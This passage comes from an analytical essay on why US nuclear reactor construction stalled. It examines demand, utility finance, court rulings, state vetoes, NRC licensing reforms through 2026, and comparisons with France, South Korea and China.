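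The control therefore supports a mixed explanation. Falling demand and a shortage of money forced utilities to cut their plans, and they cut reactors first because reactors were costly and risky, partly as a result of regulation.

### Who paid for the failures

Utilities could once assume that state commissions would let them recover the cost of whatever they built, plus a reasonable profit. They lost that assurance as reactor projects failed or finished far over budget, which gave them a reason, independent of the NRC, to avoid new reactors.

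In a prudence disallowance, a commission refuses to let a utility recover costs that the commission considers imprudent. Suppose a utility finishes a $3 billion reactor, half of it paid for with shareholders' money, and the commission disallows 20 percent. Customers pay for $2.4 billion. The utility must still repay its lenders in full, so the other $600 million comes from the shareholders, who lose 40 percent of their investment. They would not get a matching reward if the plant came in under budget, because the commission also limits profits. In 1985 New York's commission disallowed about $1.4 billion of what Long Island Lighting had spent on Shoreham.

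Most commissions let a utility recover its spending on a cancelled plant from customers over a period of years, often ten, but without profit on the unpaid balance. In the Energy Information Administration's central estimate for a ten-year recovery, investors bore about 28 percent of the cost and customers about 30 percent. Taxpayers bore the rest, because the utility could deduct the loss from its taxable income. This made cancellation cheaper for the company than it looked, and gave it less reason to finish a plant and risk the commission refusing to let it recover some of the cost from customers.

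A few states were much harsher. Oregon's voters had banned utilities from charging for property that was not in service, so its commissioner refused any recovery for Pebble Springs, regardless of whether the owners had spent the money wisely. They had lost about $293 million on the project.

The largest failure was that of the Washington Public Power Supply System, a joint agency of publicly owned utilities in Washington State, which had tried to build five reactors at once. In January 1982 it cancelled Units 4 and 5, which had construction permits and were 25 and 17 percent complete, at a loss of about $2.25 billion. Pacific Power & Light, an investor-owned utility, held 10 percent of Unit 5. The Supply System itself had no shareholders to absorb its loss, and local utilities had promised to pay their share whether or not the plants ran.

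In April 1983 the Energy Information Administration warned that defaulting could be disastrous for a public utility's ability to borrow. Two months later Washington's supreme court held that the local utilities had lacked the legal authority to make their promise. In July the Supply System defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, then the largest municipal default in American history. It finished only one of its five reactors, and had already stopped work on Unit 1, which was 60 percent complete after $2.1 billion of spending, according to the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA).

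The default and most of the large disallowances came after orders had stopped, so they cannot have caused the collapse in orders in the 1970s. They are better evidence about why orders did not return. Any lender or utility board considering a reactor in 1985 could see that a project might lose billions even if the NRC had approved it.

### Whether earlier regulation had already reduced orders

Any regulation that caused the early collapse in orders must have predated the accident. According to Pielke, the 1971 *Calvert Cliffs* court ruling on environmental reviews forced the AEC to halt reactor licensing for eighteen months while it rewrote its procedures.

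Montgomery and Quirk, writing before the accident, blame regulation for much of the industry's trouble. They attribute most cost increases up to 1970 to bottlenecks in construction, manufacturing and licensing. They argue that the main cause after 1970 was changes that opponents of new plants had brought to licensing, including environmental and antitrust reviews and stricter safety standards. They based this view on the industry's history because they thought the data too weak for a statistical test. They also found that utilities were lengthening projects themselves by suspending work when demand or financing was poor.

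Reactor orders rose as regulation tightened. Utilities ordered 21 reactors in 1971, 38 in 1972 and 42 in 1973, during and just after the disruption from the *Calvert Cliffs* ruling. They cut back only after the oil embargo. This is probably the best evidence that demand, rather than licensing, set off the collapse.

However, utilities may have needed time to learn what the new rules would cost. According to the government figures that Montgomery and Quirk use, reactors that started up in 1973 had cost an average of $240 per kilowatt, compared with $428 for those that started up in 1975 and $560 for those in 1976. So utilities got the bad news about costs at about the same time as the bad news about demand, and the annual order figures cannot separate the effects of the two.

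In the example above, a fall in demand growth from 7 to 3 percent cuts the need for new capacity by nearly two thirds, whereas orders fell by nine tenths. But utilities already had far more reactors on order than they could use, and a company in that position should order none until demand catches up. Slow growth and this surplus could therefore explain several years without orders, even if regulation had not changed.

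### How much the accident added

After the accident, utilities cancelled reactors at a higher rate. The average rate was about 6 percent a year from 1974 to 1978 and about 11 percent from 1979 to 1983, calculated from Energy Information Administration figures. Each year's rate is the number of cancellations divided by the number of reactors on order at the start of the year that did not yet have a full-power licence. If the earlier rate had continued, utilities would have cancelled about 32 reactors in the second period, rather than 54.

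The difference of 22, less than a fifth of the 124 orders that utilities eventually cancelled, is only a rough guide to the accident's effect. The years after 1979 also brought two recessions and the highest interest rates of the period, which must account for some of the 22. But cancellations might have slowed without the accident, since utilities had already dropped many of their weakest projects.

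The 1983 federal study found that the reasons utilities gave for canceling plants were spread fairly evenly across the years, except that loss of cost advantage became more common. If the accident and the NRC's response to it had become the main problem, utilities should have cited regulation much more often in later cancellations. New safety requirements may have contributed to the loss of cost advantage, so this is stronger evidence against a large direct effect of the accident than against a large effect through costs.

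The accident could have mattered more for orders that utilities never placed. Utilities had ordered only two reactors in 1978, so the accident had few orders to stop in the short run. Its effect on the following decades is harder to estimate because it depends on how many reactors utilities would have wanted once they needed new plants again.

### Why orders did not return

Demand did recover somewhat. The federal figures imply that electricity generation grew by about 2.2 percent a year from 1973 to 1983, 3.2 percent from 1983 to 1988 and 2.3 percent from 1989 to 2000. If weak demand had been the only obstacle, utilities should have started ordering reactors again by the 1990s.

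For much of this period, utilities could meet the growth in demand from plants they already had. Dozens of reactors from the old orders started up in the 1980s, and existing reactors then ran much more of the time. Nuclear output rose from 577 billion kilowatt-hours in 1990 to 754 billion in 2000, even though the number of operable reactors fell. The increase equaled the output of about 23 new 1,000-megawatt reactors.

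Competition from natural gas cannot explain why orders for nuclear plants stopped, because Congress restricted the use of gas in new power plants from 1978 to 1987. Gas became the main competitor for new plants in the 1990s, when it was cheap and a new type of plant, the combined-cycle turbine, used it efficiently. Most of the capacity that companies added around 2000 burned gas, well before its price fell again after 2008.

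Gas plants also reduced the risk of a bad forecast, because a company could build one in two or three years. If a utility with peak demand of 10,000 megawatts expects growth of between 1 and 4 percent a year, its low and high forecasts differ by about 950 megawatts after three years and by about 4,700 after twelve, the time a reactor might take. After the 1970s, utilities had good reason to prefer plants that let them forecast over a shorter period.

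Changes in the electricity market increased this preference. New laws let independent companies sell power to utilities, and in the 1990s some states began to open their markets to competition. A company without guaranteed customers could not count on recovering the cost of a reactor. In 1989 GAO reported that utilities were avoiding nuclear plants because of their cost and strong public opposition. But they were generally avoiding other large plants too, and were buying power from independent producers and Canada. This suggests that fear of the NRC was not the main obstacle, because utilities could have avoided the NRC by building large coal plants.

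Licensing probably still discouraged some utilities. Gielecki and Hewlett list regulatory complexity among the reasons for the lack of orders, along with slow demand growth, competition, unresolved nuclear waste disposal and the loss of guaranteed cost recovery. Pielke argues that gas plants are regulated more lightly than nuclear plants. If he is even partly right, regulation partly explains the competition from gas, though his figures are mostly from the past few years and do not show how large this advantage was in the 1990s.

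By the 1990s a reactor had so many disadvantages that removing any one of them would probably not have brought orders back. Faster licensing would have shortened the wait and lowered the interest bill, but it would not have guaranteed customers or protected shareholders if regulators disallowed some of the costs. Even with a guaranteed market, utilities would still have faced a licensing process that none of them had used for a new reactor since the 1970s. It is hard to tell how much that process deterred them, because few had any reason to try it in those years.

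## Licences without reactors: the tests since 2007

Utilities had good reason to try building reactors again in the mid-2000s, when natural gas was expensive and Congress was offering large subsidies for the first new ones. If NRC approval had been the only obstacle, they should have started building once they had it. The NRC licensed 14 reactors between 2012 and 2018, and two of them run today.

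A second test began in 2024, when Congress told the NRC to license reactors more efficiently. The result will be harder to interpret, because technology companies began looking for large amounts of electricity at about the same time.

### One licence instead of two

In 1989 the NRC adopted Part 52, an alternative to two-step licensing. A manufacturer can have a standard design certified once for use at any suitable site. Before choosing a reactor, a utility can obtain an early site permit, which settles most questions about a location. It then applies for a combined licence to build and operate the plant, and the review does not normally reopen questions the NRC has already settled.

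The licence lists the inspections and tests that the utility must carry out during construction, and the results that count as passing. The NRC must find that the plant has passed before anyone loads fuel. Opponents can get a hearing at that stage only if they make a preliminary case that the plant fails the listed criteria. The utility therefore learns the regulator's terms before it spends most of its money, but it has to build what the licence describes and needs an amendment for any significant departure.

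No utility applied for a combined licence until 2007. The main change in the meantime was economic. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 offered the first new reactors a tax credit of 1.8 cents per kilowatt-hour for eight years, and federal guarantees for loans covering up to 80 percent of a project's cost. It also offered the first six reactors insurance against delays caused by the NRC or by lawsuits, worth up to $500 million each for the first two. This let a company that feared the licensing process pass some of the risk to the government.

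### What became of 28 proposed reactors

Utilities filed 18 applications for 28 reactors between 2007 and 2009. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed 14 of these reactors, and the applicants withdrew or suspended their requests for the other 14. The table shows what happened to the licensed units. Most of the dates come from the NRC's *New Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Applications*.

| Plant | Units | Application | Licence | Years | Outcome |
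|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vogtle, Georgia | 2 | March 2008 | February 2012 | 3.9 | Running |
| V.C. Summer, South Carolina | 2 | March 2008 | March 2012 | 4.0 | Abandoned half-built in 2017 |
| Fermi, Michigan | 1 | September 2008 | May 2015 | 6.6 | Never started |
| South Texas | 2 | September 2007 | February 2016 | 8.4 | Never started |
| Levy, Florida | 2 | July 2008 | October 2016 | 8.2 | Never started |
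| Lee, South Carolina | 2 | December 2007 | December 2016 | 9.0 | Never started |
| North Anna, Virginia | 1 | November 2007 | June 2017 | 9.5 | Never started |
| Turkey Point, Florida | 2 | June 2009 | April 2018 | 8.8 | Never started |

The NRC refused none of the 28. The start-up Oklo applied later, in 2020, to build a small reactor in Idaho. The agency denied that application in 2022 because Oklo had not supplied enough information about possible accidents and safety systems, but left the company free to apply again.

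The NRC approved 14 reactors at eight sites under the pre-2026 rules, and utilities finished two of them. People often confuse the number approved with the number built. Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026), for example, reports a think tank's claim that the NRC has approved only two nuclear plants under those rules since 1989.

### Vogtle and V.C. Summer

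On 9 February 2012 the commissioners voted four to one to license two Westinghouse AP1000 reactors at Vogtle. The chairman, Gregory Jaczko, dissented because he wanted a binding commitment from the owners to make any changes arising from the Fukushima accident before the reactors ran. Georgia Power and its partners expected to spend about $14 billion and to have both units running by 2017. Unit 3 entered commercial service in July 2023 and Unit 4 in April 2024, each about seven years late. The project cost about $35 billion including financing.

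Much of the trouble came from construction and management. Westinghouse had not finished the detailed design when work began, and a Louisiana factory delivered prefabricated sections late and with defects. Westinghouse had agreed to pay for many of the cost overruns and filed for bankruptcy in March 2017.

V.C. Summer had the same design and contractor as Vogtle and received its licences seven weeks later. Its owners, South Carolina Electric & Gas and the state-owned utility Santee Cooper, abandoned construction in July 2017 after spending about $9 billion. Vogtle's owners continued, and Georgia's utility commission approved their decision that December. They had about $8 billion in federal loan guarantees, later raised to about $12 billion, while Summer had none. The NRC's requirements were practically identical at the two plants, so they cannot explain why only Vogtle was finished, though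 they could have made both more expensive.

### Why utilities did not start the other ten

The economic case for building reactors had weakened before the NRC issued most of the licences. Natural gas averaged almost $9 per million British thermal units in 2008 and less than $3 in 2012, as drilling in shale increased supply. Americans used no more electricity in 2017 than in 2007. Cheaper gas and flat demand hurt any company planning a large reactor, whatever the NRC did.

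The South Texas project lost its main backer, the power company NRG, in April 2011. The Fukushima accident the month before had also made the plant's Japanese partner, Tokyo Electric, unlikely to invest. The licence came almost five years later, and the remaining developer could not find investors. DTE, which owns Fermi, described its licence as an option for the future and had no immediate plan to build. Duke Energy cancelled Lee in 2017 after the Westinghouse bankruptcy. Florida Power & Light put off a decision on Turkey Point, and Dominion stopped work on North Anna 3, which it had never committed to build.

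Owners were also closing reactors that already had operating licences. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's annual series records 13 permanent shutdowns between 2013 and 2022. Some of these plants had damage that was expensive to repair, and New York State pressed for the closure of Indian Point, but several shut because they could not compete with gas. One of those was Three Mile Island Unit 1, the undamaged reactor next to the one that melted. It closed in 2019 with about 15 years left on its licence.

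### Whether licensing still mattered

Levy is the best counterexample. When Duke cancelled the construction contract in August 2013, it blamed the NRC's delays and a change in Florida's law on charging customers for reactors under development. The NRC had indeed stopped issuing final licences after a federal appeals court ruled in June 2012 that it had not properly assessed what would happen to spent fuel if the country never opened a permanent repository. The pause lasted until the agency adopted a new rule in 2014, which made it longer than the one after Three Mile Island. Duke kept its application alive and received the licence in 2016, but still did not build the plant.

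A slow review can also outlast the conditions that made a reactor attractive. Gas was expensive when most of these utilities applied but had become cheap by the time they got their answer. If the NRC had decided every case within 18 months, the licences would have come in 2009 and 2010, and more utilities might have started building. But applicants caused some of the delay themselves. Dominion, for example, changed its choice of reactor twice during the review of North Anna 3. Starting early would also have meant building from incomplete designs, in several cases with Westinghouse as the supplier, so faster licences could easily have produced more projects like Summer.

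A more modest objection is that the cost of applying can discourage companies from keeping open the option to build. Duke had spent roughly $500 million on Lee by 2017, including land and financing as well as the application. That is small next to a $14 billion plant if a company is sure to build. But if it expects to build only one in five of the plants it licenses, it spends about $2.5 billion on licensing and preparation for each plant it completes.

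Designs still changed under Part 52. In 2009 the NRC required new reactors to withstand the impact of a large airliner. Westinghouse had to redesign the thick building around the AP1000's containment, and the NRC approved the revised design only in December 2011. The rule that a plant must match its licence protects the utility from new demands, but it also turns the builder's mistakes into licensing problems. At Vogtle in 2012, inspectors found that reinforcing steel in the foundation did not match the certified design. The builders had to obtain an amendment before they could pour the concrete, which they did in March 2013, more than a year after receiving the licence.

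Regulation contributed to the cost and timing of these projects, and it may have prevented a few construction starts. But the owners of ten licensed reactors chose not to begin construction, which makes it much harder to argue that approval was the binding constraint. Anyone who still blames regulation has to argue that the rules had already made the plants uneconomic, and that depends on how much of the plants' cost the rules caused.

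### The reforms of 2024 and 2025

Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 with large majorities in both parties. The act lowered licensing fees for advanced reactors and created prizes for the first companies to deploy them. It also directed the NRC to regulate in a way that does not "unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. That instruction addresses the complaint that the agency counted the risks of reactors and ignored the harm of not having them. The NRC changed its mission statement accordingly in January 2025.

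President Trump went further on 23 May 2025 with an executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). It gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide an application to build and operate a reactor, and a year to decide whether an existing reactor can keep running. The NRC can pause these deadlines only if the applicant is at fault. Caps on the hourly fees it can collect are meant to enforce the deadlines, so a slow review would cost the agency money.

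The order also addresses ratcheting by requiring the NRC to set strict thresholds for demanding design changes once construction has begun, and to reconsider both the linear no-threshold model and the "as low as reasonably achievable" standard. Trump also ordered the agency to shrink the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the legal minimum. His evidence for the agency's failure was that only two of the reactors it had authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. But this figure depends as much on the utilities' choices as on the NRC's, since 12 licensed reactors were never finished.

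The NRC had until 23 November 2026 to issue final versions of all the new rules. By May it had finished five of the 27 rules planned under the order, according to POWER's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026). It normally completes three to six rules a year, and each takes five to seven years. The chairman, Ho Nieh, conceded that some would be late.

The most important rule so far is Part 53, a voluntary licensing route for reactors of any type, which Congress had asked for in 2019. The commissioners affirmed it in March 2026, about 21 months before the legal deadline. Older rules were written for reactors cooled by ordinary water and often prescribe particular equipment. Under Part 53, an applicant proposes measures of risk and uses a detailed risk assessment to show that its design meets them. Campbell (2026) notes in *Navigating Nuclear* that the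 final rule drops the phrase "as low as reasonably achievable" and refers instead to the NRC's general radiation standards. Those standards still contain the principle, so the change may be smaller than it looks until the agency decides what to do about them.

Two more final rules came in the autumn. One lets commercial licence applicants reuse test data from reactors that the Department of Energy or the military has authorised. The other sets deadlines for contested hearings and applies to cases announced from 3 December 2026. According to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), the NRC abandoned a proposal that would have restricted representation by non-lawyers and hurt local opponents most.

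The broadest change was still a proposal in the summer. The 553-page document would rewrite much of Parts 50 and 52, including the legal definition of "construction". When the NRC published it in July, Nieh told reporters that the commissioners would consider a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, as POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports. That timetable would miss Trump's deadline.

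### Test reactors outside the NRC

A companion order, *Executive Order 14301* (2025), opened a route around the NRC for reactors that do not sell power. It put test reactors under the Department of Energy and set up a pilot programme for building them outside the national laboratories. The goal was for at least three to reach criticality, the point at which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself, by 4 July 2026.

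Four companies started reactors within a month: Antares in Idaho on 4 June, Valar Atomics in Utah on 18 June, and Deployable Energy and Aalo Atomics in Idaho on 30 June and 4 July. Aalo went from breaking ground to a chain reaction in eight months, according to POWER's *Aalo Atomics' Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL* (2026). This suggests that small companies can move quickly when an agency wants them to.

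It is weaker evidence about commercial power. Aalo and Valar reached criticality at essentially zero power, which tests the physics of the core but does not require the plant to remove much heat. POWER's *Valar Atomic's Ward 250 Becomes Second Reactor to Go Critical* (2026) gives an initial test rating of 100 kilowatts of heat for Valar's machine. A new Vogtle reactor produces about 34,000 times as much. Anyone who wants to sell electricity from one of these designs to the public will still need an NRC licence.

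### The permits of 2026

In March 2026 the NRC issued its first construction permit for a commercial power reactor since 1979, to TerraPower for a sodium-cooled reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming. It issued two more later that year.

| Plant | Capacity (MW) | Application | Permit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kemmerer 1, Wyoming | 345 | March 2024 | March 2026 | Under construction since April 2026 |
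| Clinch River 1, Tennessee | 300 | May 2025 | Later in 2026 | No construction date announced |
| Long Mott, Texas (four reactors) | 320 | March 2025 | November 2026 | Owner has not decided to build |

The reviews were fast, although some descriptions make them sound faster than they were. The "less than 18 months" given for Kemmerer in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Issues First Commercial Reactor Construction Approval in 10 Years* (2026) covers only the staff's technical review. The whole process took about 22 months from when the NRC accepted the application and two years from when it was filed. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit* (2026) puts the decision five months ahead of the original timetable. TerraPower had also worked with NRC staff for more than two years before it applied, which a deadline that starts with the application does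 not count.

These permits cover less than a combined licence. All three projects use the old two-step process, so their owners must apply again before they can load fuel. The commissioners stressed that Kemmerer's permit "does not constitute approval of the design", according to POWER's *A Historic First*. The owners therefore face the risk that Part 52 was supposed to remove. If the NRC finds a serious problem at Kemmerer around 2030, TerraPower will already have spent most of the money.

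It is also unclear how much credit the reforms deserve. Mondaq's *TerraPower Successfully Navigates The NRC Permitting Process* (2026) points out that the NRC reviewed Kemmerer under its existing regulations, before the rules required by the ADVANCE Act were ready. The agency had already issued a permit for a small research reactor at Abilene Christian University in Texas in September 2024, 25 months after the application. But it shortened its schedule for Kemmerer in July 2025, two months after Trump's order, and political pressure can speed up a review even if no rule has changed.

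Kemmerer is due to be finished in 2030 or early 2031, at least three years later than the Department of Energy originally planned. In 2022 TerraPower announced a delay of at least two years because the only commercial supplier of its special fuel was Russian. Licensing was not the main reason Kemmerer is late. Dow, the chemical company that owns Long Mott, will consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026). Its executives say the decision depends on competitiveness, readiness and whether the company can afford the capital. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) has a permit for Clinch River, which it owns, but no construction date, according to T&D World's *TVA Receives Construction Permit for Clinch River BWRX-300 Advanced Nuclear Reactor*.

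At the end of 2026, one of the three permitted plants is under construction. The three plants together would supply 965 megawatts, less than a single new reactor at Vogtle supplies. Trump's order set a target of adding about 300,000 megawatts by 2050.

### Subsidy and data centres

All three projects depend on federal help. Kemmerer and Long Mott belong to a Department of Energy programme that shares the cost of first-of-a-kind reactors. TVA is federally owned, and the department has selected it for up to $400 million towards Clinch River. The Western Journal's *AI's Power Hunger Was Just Given a Nuclear Answer* (2026) reports that the same amount is on offer to the reactor company Holtec for two reactors in Michigan whose permit application was still under review this autumn. No project without such support has yet received one of the new commercial permits.

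Data centres had less to do with these three plants than the publicity suggests. Kemmerer stands near a retiring coal plant, and the Department of Energy chose TerraPower for its programme in 2020, before the boom in AI. Long Mott would supply power and steam to a chemical complex.

Technology companies have mattered more to projects further back in the queue. In autumn 2024 Google agreed to buy power from future Kairos reactors, and Amazon led a $500 million investment in X-energy, the designer of Long Mott's reactors. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of Three Mile Island Unit 1 for twenty years if its owner restarted it. The plant had closed because it was losing money, and its owner decided to reopen it once it had a buyer for its power. These deals came after the ADVANCE Act but before Trump's orders. A buyer who expects licensing to become easier may be more willing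 to sign, so even here the effects of demand and licensing reform are hard to separate.

### The critics' case

Critics worry first that the NRC is losing experienced reviewers. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost "the very senior, most experienced folks". FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the White House's next budget would cut nearly 200 more full-time staff. An agency with fewer experts and a fixed deadline has to ask fewer questions or rely more on the applicant's answers. The new permits may show that the NRC has become more efficient, but quick approvals would also be the first sign of shallow reviews.

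The Union of Concerned Scientists and state energy bodies in Oregon and New York objected to the rule on reusing federal test data. Opponents argued that the rule could bypass independent civilian oversight, since some of the data may be classified and the Department of Energy and the military accept different levels of risk. The NRC replied that it will still review each application independently and that safety requirements have not changed, and it added language to the rule to make this explicit. The objection still has some force, because the Department of Energy is promoting the reactors it authorises, as the AEC once did.

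The agency has also reduced some outside checks. In November 2026 it narrowed the role of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026). The AEC had overridden the committee's doubts in 1956. For Long Mott, the NRC wrote a shorter environmental assessment instead of a full impact statement. Nieh has acknowledged, when discussing licence renewals, that an assessment lacks the public meeting and comment period that come with a draft statement.

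The more basic worry is the NRC's independence. Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025, and the White House now reviews the agency's rules before they become final. Supporters of the reforms can fairly answer that elected officials should decide how to weigh safety against cheap and clean power, and that Congress asked for a different balance. But a commissioner who can lose the job over an unwelcome vote has a reason to approve a reactor whose safety is in doubt. There is no evidence yet that safety has declined, although none of the newly permitted commercial reactors will run for several years, and a serious flaw might take much longer to appear.

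### How the second test could come out

If several of these plants are finished, both explanations will fit the result, because demand, subsidy and licensing all improved within about two years. Telling the explanations apart requires cases where only one of the three changed.

Ontario's public utility is building the same reactor design at Darlington that TVA wants to build at Clinch River. Canada's regulator took about two and a half years to approve construction, longer than the NRC took for Clinch River. The provincial government gave the go-ahead the next month, in May 2025, and work began. TVA has its permit but no start date. One pair of plants is weak evidence, but it fits the view that a committed buyer and public money matter more than a year of review.

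The regulatory explanation would be stronger if many companies began applying without subsidies, especially under Part 53, and broke ground soon after getting their permits. It would be stronger still if reactors built under settled requirements cost close to what was estimated, since the strongest version of the argument concerns the effect of rule changes during construction. Kemmerer will provide the first evidence on this, though a first-of-a-kind plant can go over budget for many reasons.

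The demand explanation would be stronger if Dow and TVA left their permits unused, as the owners of Fermi and Turkey Point did with their licences, or if technology companies kept ordering gas plants when they could get a reactor permit in 18 months. The clearest evidence would come from a slump in data-centre construction while the new rules stayed in force. If reactor applications then collapsed as orders did in 1975, it would be hard to blame the regulator.

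## Whether the regulator acted alone

A commercial reactor needed the NRC's consent, but it also needed permission from its state, money from lenders and a licence that would survive in court. A project the NRC had approved could still end if it lacked any of the other three.

Suppose a reactor needs approval from five bodies that decide independently, and each approves 90 percent of plants. About 59 percent of plants get all five approvals, and abolishing one of the bodies would raise this only to 66 percent. If one of the five instead approves only 50 percent, about 33 percent of plants get through, and abolishing that body would double that share. Blaming a single agency makes sense if it was much stricter than the others, but less so if the same public fear led several bodies to refuse the same plants, because the others would have stopped those plants anyway.

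### Courts

The courts made licensing stricter against the regulator's wishes. The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in January 1970, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their actions. The AEC read the law narrowly. It thought reactors were better for the environment than fossil-fuel plants, and it feared a "quantum leap" in licensing time. In December 1970 it proposed to rely on other agencies' environmental assessments and to have its licensing boards consider environmental questions only if a party to the case raised them.

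Environmental groups sued over Calvert Cliffs, a plant under construction in Maryland. In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's interpretation "makes a mockery of the Act", and the agency had to do its own full reviews. Walker and Wellock write that the AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger, chose not to appeal, and that utilities with nearly finished plants protested. The agency therefore bears some responsibility for the long disruption that followed. But Congress had written the law, private groups had brought the case and judges had decided it, while the agency itself wanted to license reactors faster.

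The same appeals court intervened again in July 1976, when it found that the regulator had not properly examined the effects of nuclear waste and sent back the licence of Vermont Yankee, a reactor that had been running since 1972. It also sent back the construction permits for Midland, a plant in Michigan. The NRC stopped issuing construction permits and full-power licences from August to November while it worked out how to respond.

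In April 1978 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the appeals court in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council*. It held that judges could not make an agency follow procedures beyond those the law required, and that the choice to try nuclear energy belonged to Congress and the states. The decision removed one source of uncertainty, but reactor orders did not recover. Midland's owner won in the Supreme Court but abandoned the plant in 1984 after years of construction problems. Courts could still enforce the environmental law itself, and the appeals court did so in 2012 in a ruling that halted final licences.

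### State laws

States could not set their own safety standards. In 1969 Minnesota tried to limit a new plant's radioactive releases to about 3 percent of what the AEC allowed. The owner sued, and by 1972 the federal courts had ruled that only the federal government could regulate radiation hazards.

California's legislature found a way around this. Shortly before the state voted in June 1976 on Proposition 15, which could have forced existing reactors to cut their output, the legislature passed milder laws. Voters then rejected the proposition by about two to one. One of the new laws banned further plants until there was a federally approved way to dispose of high-level waste, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1983. The stated concern was economic, since a reactor with nowhere to send its spent fuel might have to shut down or face unpredictable costs.

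The law had stopped a project well before the Court ruled. San Diego Gas & Electric wanted to build two reactors at Sundesert, in the California desert. The legislature refused to exempt them from the law, and the company gave up in 1978, the year before the accident at Three Mile Island.

In November 1980 Oregon's voters adopted a similar condition and also required a statewide vote on each new plant. The Pebble Springs plant was still waiting for its NRC construction permits. Even with the permits, its owners could not have built it until there was somewhere to put the waste and Oregonians had voted for the plant.

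Formal state refusals contributed to only six of the 100 cancellations the Energy Information Administration examined. That suggests the states were a minor cause, but the count leaves out plants that utilities never proposed. Anyone who argues that the NRC deterred applications has to allow that a state moratorium could too.

### Shoreham and Seabrook

Governors gained a new way to block reactors after Three Mile Island. Congress pressed the NRC to improve emergency planning, and the agency required every utility to have a plan for evacuating people within 10 miles of its plant. The plans depended on state and local police, fire and civil defence services. The NRC could not compel these services to take part, and it knew that a state could block a reactor by refusing.

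New York State refused to join in emergency planning or drills for the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island. Governor Mario Cuomo and other officials said it would be impossible to evacuate the island after a major accident. The plant's supporters replied that the rules did not require evacuating the whole island. Because the state would not take part, the finished plant had only a low-power licence. In February 1989 its owner, Long Island Lighting, agreed never to operate it in return for higher electricity prices and other concessions. The NRC granted a full-power licence two months later, but the plant never entered commercial service.

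Seabrook is in New Hampshire, but its 10-mile zone extended into Massachusetts. Governor Michael Dukakis, influenced largely by the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, refused to cooperate because he thought the crowded beaches nearby could not be evacuated. In 1988 the NRC adopted what it called a "realism rule", which assumed that officials would do their best to protect people in a real emergency, whatever they said beforehand. This let the agency judge a plan the utility had written without the state's help, and it licensed Seabrook on that basis in 1990.

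The NRC's new rule covered both Shoreham and Seabrook, so it does not explain why the two plants ended differently. New York probably prevailed because it had more leverage. Its utility commission set Long Island Lighting's prices and had already refused to let the company charge customers for part of what it spent on Shoreham. Massachusetts had no such power over Seabrook's main owner, a New Hampshire company. The company went bankrupt in January 1988, partly because New Hampshire barred utilities from charging customers for unfinished plants.

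Seabrook is evidence against the claim that the NRC wanted to stop reactors. Two years after Chernobyl, when new reactors were very unpopular, the agency changed its own rules to get around a state's refusal.

### Congress and public opinion

Congress shares responsibility for how the NRC used its veto, though it never ordered a halt. In November 1979 the House voted down a six-month moratorium on construction permits. Congress ended one project directly in 1983, by cutting off money for the Clinch River breeder reactor. It could have rewritten the NRC's mandate at any time, as it did in 2024, but for 45 years after the accident it left the agency's basic duty to put safety first largely intact.

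Public opinion had turned against new reactors. A majority of Americans supported expanding nuclear power in the early 1970s, but nearly two thirds opposed it by 1984, according to *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS. In May 1986, just after Chernobyl, 78 percent of respondents in one poll opposed building more plants. But most people did not want to close existing plants.

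Public hostility stops a reactor only when someone with power acts on it. Cuomo and Dukakis did, and sometimes voters could act directly. In 1989 voters in Sacramento, whose utility was publicly owned, chose to close Rancho Seco, a reactor with a full-power licence. Organised interests also exploited public fear. Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024) reports that the economists Makarin, Qian and Wang find that fossil fuel companies and coal miners in the United States and Britain used Chernobyl to lobby successfully against new plants.

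### France, South Korea and China

If having one central licensing authority were enough to stall nuclear power, other countries with central licensing should have stalled too. Several built quickly.

| Country and period | Who approved reactors | Who built them | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1980s | The government, advised by a safety office in the industry ministry | EDF, a state monopoly | More than 40 connected to the grid |
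| South Korea, 1980s | The Ministry of Science and Technology | KEPCO, a state-controlled utility | 8 connected to the grid |
| China, 2022–25 | The State Council (the cabinet), then the National Nuclear Safety Administration | Competing state-owned companies | 10 or 11 approved each year |
| United States, 1980–90 | The NRC for safety, the states for need and cost | Mostly private utilities | 49 full-power licences, no construction permits |

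The NRC approved about as many finished reactors as France connected in roughly the same period. But France began more than a dozen new reactor projects after 1979, while the United States began none.

One reason is that the officials who approved reactors in these countries worked for governments that had already decided to build them. France's industry ministry oversaw both energy supply and reactor safety, and South Korea's science ministry promoted nuclear technology while licensing it. Both resembled the AEC more than the NRC. In China, the safety administration reviews projects that the cabinet has already chosen.

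In these countries, fewer other bodies could also block a plant. EDF did not have to persuade a state utility commission or private shareholders, and local governments had little power to stop it. Csereklyei (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy*, contrasts this kind of backing with American licensing, where federal and state regulators reviewed plants separately. She adds that American utilities chose many different designs, each with its own licensing process, while China chose to use only a few. A single regulator can work quickly when it reviews the same reactor repeatedly.

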